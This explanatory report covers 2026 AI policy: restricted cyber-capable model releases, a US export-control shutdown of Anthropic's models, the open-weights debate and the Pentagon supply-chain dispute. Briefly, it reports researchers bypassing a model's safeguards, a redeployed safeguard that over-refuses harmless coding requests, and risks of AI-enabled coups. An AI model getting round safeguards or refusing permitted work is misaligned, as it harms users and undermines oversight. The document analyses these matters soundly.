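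On 7 April, Anthropic announced 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. It also extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and were finding them faster than people could check, report and repair them.

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in more than 15 countries. Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, compared with the 200 or so organisations in the programme.

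On 9 June, nine weeks after the April announcement, Anthropic released a public version, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that block many cybersecurity requests. It gave Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards good enough.

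OpenAI split access to its own strongest model in a similar way in September. It rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals, who must apply and qualify.

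Ordinary customers of both companies can therefore use a frontier model to draft a lawsuit or plan a campaign, but they are much further behind in hacking.

### The export-control order of June 2026

Fable 5 had been public for three days when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Fortune (2026) had reported the shutdown by 12:25 the next morning.

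The government acted after researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic thought the problem was minor and didn't justify withdrawing a product available to hundreds of millions of people. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that, before the order, the department had never treated access to an AI model over the internet as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using cloud software remotely was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give it power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. But a lawsuit can't restore access within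 hours, so a government that needs a model switched off for only a few weeks may not mind losing the case later.

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The State of AI reported that he could change the list at any time. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 started to return the next day.

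Customers still had AI during those weeks because Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models stayed online. Most people lost only the difference between the best model and the next best. Foreign governments had more reason to worry, including friendly ones that had no dispute over the model. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiations, and that the EU lost it within days. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the shutdown had set back allies' cyber capabilities.

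Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the redeployed model has a new safeguard, which blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work with its testers and a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research.

In a post quoted by NDTV Profit (2026), Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "ensure alignment across the US Government". Fortune took him to mean that Fable was aligned with US interests, but he may only have meant that government departments agreed with one another. Nothing in the public record suggests that the government asked for a model loyal to it. However, a government that can withhold permission to operate would have a lot of leverage if it did ask, and customers couldn't easily tell whether the company had agreed.

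### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI accepted government limits on the release of GPT-5.6 before anyone ordered it to. On 26 June, it released the model to about 20 companies, each approved by the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had shown the government the model in advance and had expected to release it in stages, but it had not expected to need approval for each customer. It planned a broad release within weeks.

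Fortune noted that OpenAI called its arrangement voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. An executive order of 2 June had asked developers to voluntarily submit new models for up to 30 days of testing before release. But OpenAI was deciding whether to cooperate two weeks after the same government had shut down a competitor's best product. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI objected that such a process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners".

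The two cases weaken the defence of hosted access that a customer cut off by one company can go to another. The US government was limiting access to the newest models of two leading developers at the same time. Google's models were still available, as were older ones from all three companies, but all three are American and a similar order could apply to any of them.

### Kimi K3 and the open-weights letter

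Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July, claiming that it performed "competitively" with Fable 5, according to Fortune. The company published the weights on 27 July (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The US government could tell Hugging Face, the American website that hosts the files, to delete them, but this would not affect copies people had already downloaded.

The launch intensified an argument in Washington about whether to restrict open-weight models. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two companies were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open models. Others, including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, saw a danger of *regulatory capture*, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competition.

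Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) followed two days later, and 235 companies had signed it by early August. The signatories argue that open weights keep customers from depending on one supplier and let many more people look for a model's faults. They think that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", because closed models can also fail or fall into the wrong hands. They admit that developers lose control of weights after publishing them, but want policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions".

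Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Kimi K3's debut triggered the letter. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, thought the signatories had good reason to worry about restrictions after what happened to Fable 5. OpenAI signed the letter within days of Axios' report that OpenAI was warning about open models. Google also signed.

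Commercial interests explain some of this. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that how a company makes money helps predict its position. Nvidia, whose chief executive promoted the letter, sells chips to anyone running a model, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their own models. These interests don't make either side wrong, but they do make a list of 235 companies weaker evidence than it looks, since many of them would save money by using free models.

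Eight of Glasswing's 11 launch partners, including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, signed the letter, which warned about leaving critical technology "in the hands of a few providers". Three months earlier, they had accepted private access to a model that almost nobody else could use. The two positions are compatible if the partners think only a few exceptional models need restricting, but the letter doesn't say which models those would be.

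### Anthropic's reasons for not signing

Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a company statement that Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He agreed with the signatories that open weights strengthen competition, at least for some uses, and give customers more control.

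Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States and use it to dominate other countries militarily or repress its own people. This danger exists whether or not anyone publishes the weights, since the worst model might be one trained in secret and given only to an army or a security ministry. His second fear is that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. He thinks open weights might make this worse, because safeguards are hard to apply to them and nobody can recall them. But he sees no point in banning American businesses from using such models, because terrorists are unlikely to operate as legitimate American businesses.

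He disagreed that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, particularly in biology, where defences could take years to deploy. He wants the United States to keep advanced chips from China, stop companies from distilling American models on an industrial scale, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

The testing proposal would affect open-weight models most. A hosted model that fails a test can return with better safeguards, as Fable 5 did after the Amazon report. Users can remove safeguards from their own copies of an open-weight model, so there might be no acceptable fix, and failing would then amount to a ban. Whoever ran the tests would decide which models the public could own. Amodei also concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, which would require China's agreement.

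### American policy by November 2026

The United States had not banned Chinese open-weight models by mid-October. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, reported that the government had not put the models' developers on the Entity List, its main list of foreign organisations subject to export restrictions. The government was instead using narrower measures, such as bans on government purchases, and American companies were trying to make their own models harder to distil.

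Khawam (2026) argued in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only if the controls target the right bottlenecks. Compute is an obvious candidate. In November, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, issued a rule on remote access to advanced American chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power.

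The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 scores about 15,800 on this measure, so the limit equals about 760 H100s, enough to run roughly 30 copies of Kimi K3. A Chinese company can still rent less than this without triggering the rule, or use chips already in China.

The rule can also apply to chips that a foreign data centre already owns, if the data centre later starts renting that much computing power to a Chinese company. A country that buys American chips to become independent would therefore still need American permission for some uses of them. The same rule repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which had extended export controls to model weights. The Trump administration had already said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. By late 2026, American policy did more to limit how many copies of a model Chinese companies could run than to stop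 people from obtaining models.

### What people keep when access ends

How much a user can lose depends on who runs the model as well as who made it. An open-weight model running in someone else's data centre falls between hosted access and full ownership.

| Kind of access | Who can end it | What the user has afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 through Anthropic | Anthropic or the US government | Finished work, and any other models still available |
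| Kimi K3 through a cloud company | That company or the government where it operates | The same model, if another company will host it |
| Kimi K3 on one's own servers | Someone who can seize the servers or cut their power | Everything, until then |

Fable 5 was unavailable for about 19 days, or 5% of a year. A business might accept that in exchange for a much better model the rest of the time. People who want AI as protection against a ruler can't reason this way, because the ruler would choose when the outage happened. A weaker model that they are sure to have during a crisis could be worth more to them than a stronger one that becomes unavailable when the crisis starts.

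A downloaded model keeps its abilities but falls behind as other models improve. For some work this hardly matters. Kimi K3 will translate a leaflet as well in 2028 as it did in 2026. But if it is used to protect a network in 2028, it will miss flaws that attackers can find with newer models. Its users can train it further on their own data, though they would need a lot of compute to keep up. They also can't rely on getting a successor, since Moonshot could stop publishing weights or the Chinese government could order it to stop.

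The strongest argument for openness is that no single party can shut down an open model everywhere. One letter was enough to remove Fable 5 from every country in an evening, whereas removing Kimi K3 would require finding every copy in every jurisdiction. Only organisations with suitable servers are fully protected, because Kimi K3 needs at least two dozen high-end chips to run. But if a few hundred universities, companies and governments in different countries ran it, a complete shutdown would be very difficult.

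Those who favour restriction can also cite the June episode. When Amazon's researchers reported a problem, Anthropic could stop everyone from using the model, change the safeguards and put the corrected version back online. If somebody discovers next year that Kimi K3 can help make a pathogen, Moonshot will have no way to correct the copies that people already have. Testing before release reduces this danger, but testers can miss abilities that users find later with better tools. An unnecessary shutdown also does harm, but a company can end it after 19 days, whereas it can't take back a model it should not have published.

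The release of Kimi K3 doesn't yet show whether the worst of these fears are justified. British and American government testers found the model well behind the best American models at hacking, and it hasn't been out long enough to show much about misuse. An open-weight model as capable as Mythos would be a much harder test.

### Whether restricted release is prudence or exclusive access

A critic quoted by The Next Web thinks Anthropic is reluctant about open weights because they compete "with their corporate economic strategy". The Next Web presents Glasswing as the company's alternative to releasing open weights. The programme can look like a sensible precaution or like the exclusive access to superhuman abilities that Forethought considers a risk factor for coups.

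Several facts support the kinder reading. The partners found flaws in software that billions of people use. The programme grew from about 50 organisations to about 200 in two months, and the public soon got a version of a newer Mythos-class model. Forethought itself recommends giving hacking abilities first to people who secure critical systems. The best estimates in 2026 put open-weight models about half a year behind in hacking, so a delay of that length might let defenders repair a lot of software before attackers could run comparable models.

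But Forethought also wants several parties to monitor whoever has such abilities, and Anthropic itself chose the members of Glasswing. After 12 June, the government decided who could use Mythos 5, and the first organisations it approved were all American. Chatham House also cites reports that Anthropic engineers help the US National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. If those reports are right, Mythos was available for attack as well as defence while most people had no access to it.

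Finding flaws faster than people can repair them creates another problem, because whoever knows about a flaw could exploit it until a repair is ready. Anthropic published coded fingerprints of some unrepaired flaws, which will let it prove later what it had found without revealing the details now. This helps with accountability, but it doesn't stop anyone inside the programme from misusing what they know.

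A restriction that is really about safety should loosen once defenders have fixed most of the flaws the model can find, or once similar models are freely available. Anthropic's new access levels in October were a step in that direction, though the company still decides who qualifies. It has suggested that an independent body of companies and governments might eventually run projects like Glasswing. That body, rather than a company that sells the model, would then choose the members, but it would also need legal protection from orders like the one Anthropic received in June.

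## Case reports on rival developers under government pressure in 2026

The June export-control order stopped Anthropic from supplying models that it wanted to sell. Earlier in the year, the US government had objected that Anthropic would not supply AI for every lawful military purpose. That dispute is the best test so far of the version of the claim that relies on a few competing developers to keep power in check. When one developer refuses a powerful customer, its rivals can back the refusal or take the contract.

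### The two uses Anthropic would not permit

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic's terms already let the department use Claude for offensive cyber operations and analysing foreign intelligence. Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), but it would not permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

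Anthropic thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight without human control. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, officials can buy location data from commercial brokers, and they could use AI to turn billions of these records into a profile of every citizen without breaking a promise to stay within the law.

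These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the department used the copies of Claude on its systems, and it couldn't switch them off.

### The department's demands and the "supply chain risk" label

On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's Dario Amodei on 24 February and told him the department had "many other vendors" who would never hold a veto over it. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, Hegseth would designate it a *supply chain risk*, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier as a danger to its systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and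 the second treated it as essential.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it, even non-military business. Hegseth's department sent formal notices on 4 March under two laws. The department usually reserves the label it applied to Anthropic for companies with ties to foreign adversaries.

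### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Anthropic filed two suits on 9 March, one in California and one in Washington, DC, because Congress had assigned challenges under one of the laws to the appeals court in Washington. On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked the label challenged in California, but the Washington court refused to suspend the other label while it considered the case. The two courts issued their final rulings a month apart.

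| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the law covers | An adversary who might sabotage a system | Anyone who might manipulate a product so that it stops working, whatever their motive |
| Why the department acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Lin struck the label down | The label stands, by two votes to one |

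The courts disagreed less about the technology than these results suggest. Lin found that Anthropic had no back door into models it had delivered, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority answered that the department would also need future versions, each of which Anthropic shapes in training. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but considered them irrelevant under that law.

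The surviving supply chain risk label lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their Pentagon work. It does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's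 Case Next?*, 2026).

The department's technology chief, Emil Michael, said on 20 November that it still considered Anthropic a risk and did not use Claude for "war activities". Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which relays his interview with CNBC, also quotes him saying that Anthropic forbids battlefield management and weapons development. The restrictions he describes are much broader than the two in the California court's account.

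### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines". The department may not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as a social credit system. Two of these are limits Anthropic had insisted on.

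The contract language that OpenAI published is weaker than this list. It allows "all lawful purposes" and forbids using the AI to independently direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The department writes that policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it signed, so the department couldn't loosen the limits by changing them later. The published text dates one directive on autonomous weapons, but not the general phrase about law and policy.

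On 2 March, OpenAI and the department added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from commercial sources. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the service. These additions address much of Anthropic's worry about surveillance, although the word "intentionally" leaves it unclear whether the clause covers data that the department collects by accident.

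OpenAI relies more on technical control than on the wording. Its models run only in the cloud, not on drones or other equipment in the field. OpenAI operates the filters that check how the department uses the models, and its security-cleared engineers work with the department. OpenAI might therefore be able to block a forbidden use, which the company the department replaced could only object to.

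If OpenAI ever blocked one, it could face the same label as Anthropic. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that any replacement supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being legally labelled a national security threat. At the hearing in May, another judge called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The same description applies equally to OpenAI's models.

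It is unclear how much the two companies' offers differed. A State Department official said that OpenAI and xAI had accepted the same compromise that Anthropic rejected, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. OpenAI said it didn't know why Anthropic had failed to reach such a deal. Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that later leaked.

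### How a second supplier weakens a refusal

A government with one supplier of advanced AI has to persuade or coerce that supplier. If it has several, it needs only one to agree. Suppose it asks four developers for something dangerous, and each independently has an 80% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one agrees is 59%, compared with 20% if there were only one developer. If the government punishes the first to refuse, and this lowers each of the other three developers' chance of refusing to 50%, the chance that at least one agrees rises to 90%.

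The replacement doesn't have to be the best model, and the next best is rarely far behind because developers overtake one another so often. Something similar happened with an earlier military project, Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands of Google employees protested against it in 2018. Google let its contract expire, and other companies, including Palantir, continued the work.

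Competition also protects the state from its suppliers. A developer with a monopoly could, for example, refuse to let the government use its AI to investigate the developer, and officials would have no other supplier. AFPI, a think tank allied with the Trump administration, argues that a company embedded in military systems shouldn't hold "a private veto over lawful operations", because executives are not accountable to voters. Michael claimed that Anthropic wanted the department to call it in real time for permission to make exceptions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy, but the worry about private vetoes doesn't depend on Michael's claim.

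So the value of competition depends on who is seeking unchecked power. Rival suppliers help the state resist a company executive who seeks it, because an honest official can replace his company with another. They also help a head of state who wants AI to use against his own people, because if one supplier refuses, he can ask the next.

Replacing a developer can take time, though. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a report that Claude was "deeply embedded" in military systems and that the armed forces were still using it in their bombing campaign in Iran. The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude. But the delay gave Anthropic little leverage, because the company couldn't switch off the copies it had already delivered.

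Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability gave Anthropic more leverage. In April, weeks after the department labelled the company a risk, White House officials were discussing how to work with it on Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using the model. A developer with something nobody else can supply is much harder to exclude. However, this gives a developer the most bargaining power when it is furthest ahead, which is also when it would be most dangerous itself.

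Developers could restore the veto if they all refused the same uses. OpenAI says several other frontier developers share its red lines. But each developer could win business by allowing those uses, and an agreement among competitors to turn away a customer might violate antitrust law. A group of companies that could deny a government all frontier AI would also be a concentration of power.

### What rivals, employees and courts did

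OpenAI took the contract and also defended Anthropic. It told the government that Anthropic should not receive the label, asked it to offer every developer the same contract terms, and urged officials to resolve the dispute. OpenAI may have been sincere, but it also had a selfish reason to oppose a punishment it might one day face.

Employees of rival companies OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed an amicus brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Trade associations, retired military officers and 149 former judges also filed in support of Anthropic. AFPI filed the only amicus brief for the government in the Washington case. This support for Anthropic did not leave the department short of AI, because the employees objected to the punishment but did not stop their own companies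 from supplying models.

The courts protected Anthropic's business but did not give it a veto. Lin wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier, but she struck down the attempt to punish Anthropic more widely. Her ruling mattered because Hegseth had banned all commercial dealings between Anthropic and military contractors, which could have forced many large companies to choose between using Claude and keeping their military contracts.

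Anthropic says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business. It still raised $81.3 billion when it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. It could refuse its most powerful customer because it had many others, and a court stopped the government from driving them away. A small developer that depended on military contracts might have given in by the deadline.

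The American cases can't show what would happen in a country where the courts obey the government or the state is the main buyer of AI. They also became public because Anthropic refused and then sued. Outsiders may never hear about a developer that quietly accepts an improper request, so public disputes probably make developers look more willing to resist than they are. Nobody in this dispute was openly trying to seize power, and a ruler who was might act before a court ruled or disobey its ruling.

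### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September, four days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". He said he would name someone to oversee it.

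The accord could add a check on the developers. An outside auditor might notice an executive giving himself secret access to a model, and could report it to a board committee instead of to that executive. Forethought's proposals against AI-enabled coups rely on outside auditors for much the same reason. A common standard also makes a careful company less likely to lose business to a careless one. Anthropic's signature suggests that a company can fight the government in court and still take part.

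But the accord could also make the companies less independent of the government. All three measures constrain the companies but not what the government may ask of them. By September, every company that signed had seen what happened to Anthropic after it refused the Pentagon, and how the government shut down Anthropic's best product in June. They might reasonably have doubted that they could decline a voluntary accord without consequences. If the overseer's good opinion came to influence contracts or export licences, the companies would have another reason to avoid offending the president. The six companies might then be less of a check on him than they would be without a shared overseer.

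The choice of auditors could decide which reading is right. An auditor appointed by the company's board who can publish unwelcome findings about the company and its government customers would be a real check. One who reports only to a presidential appointee would mostly give the president information. An accord without legal force might make little difference either way.

Some companies have closer ties to the government than the accord creates. On 30 September, Hegseth set up Project Meridian, a panel on future military technology. Elon Musk, whose company supplies AI to the department, helps lead it under Michael, the official who wrote the case against Anthropic. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reports that three watchdog groups have sued over the panel's secrecy and that a judge described it as "entirely opaque". MITRE, the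 non-profit that runs the project, says taking part brings no advantage in winning contracts. But a developer is poorly placed to restrain a government if its owner helps that government decide what weapons it needs.

### How developers could check one another

One developer checks another if it makes an abuse of power harder to carry out or hide. Taking market share counts only if it has that effect. A developer could check a rival by exposing its conduct, hiring away its staff, suing it, or selling products that protect people from it.

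The clearest example of exposure by a rival in 2026 is the Amazon report that led to the June shutdown of Fable 5. Amazon builds its own AI models, so the case shows that one developer can find a fault in another's product and prompt a powerful response. But the report revealed a weakness in safeguards and gave no sign of a plot.

OpenAI and Anthropic also criticised each other's safeguards during the Pentagon dispute. OpenAI said other developers had reduced or removed their guardrails for national security work. In his memo, Amodei accused OpenAI and the department of lying. Each company had an interest in making the other look bad, but outsiders could compare their specific claims with the published contract.

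A rival developer can weaken a project that depends on a few talented people by hiring them, and it gives employees who object to their leaders' plans somewhere else to go. Dario and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021 after leaving OpenAI. This check would become less effective if AI took over most of the research, because a rival can't hire away a model.

Lawsuits between technology companies usually protect commercial interests. Apple, for example, is suing OpenAI over trade secrets. Such a case can still force a company to hand over internal documents, which might reveal worse conduct than the original complaint alleged. But courts are slow, and a developer would need some evidence of wrongdoing before it could sue.

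Defensive products don't require anyone to prove wrongdoing. Through Project Glasswing, for example, Google and Microsoft could use a competitor's model to repair their own software. Each repair makes that software harder for anyone to attack, including another AI developer. The protection is weaker against the developer that supplied the model, because that developer may have found the same flaws first.
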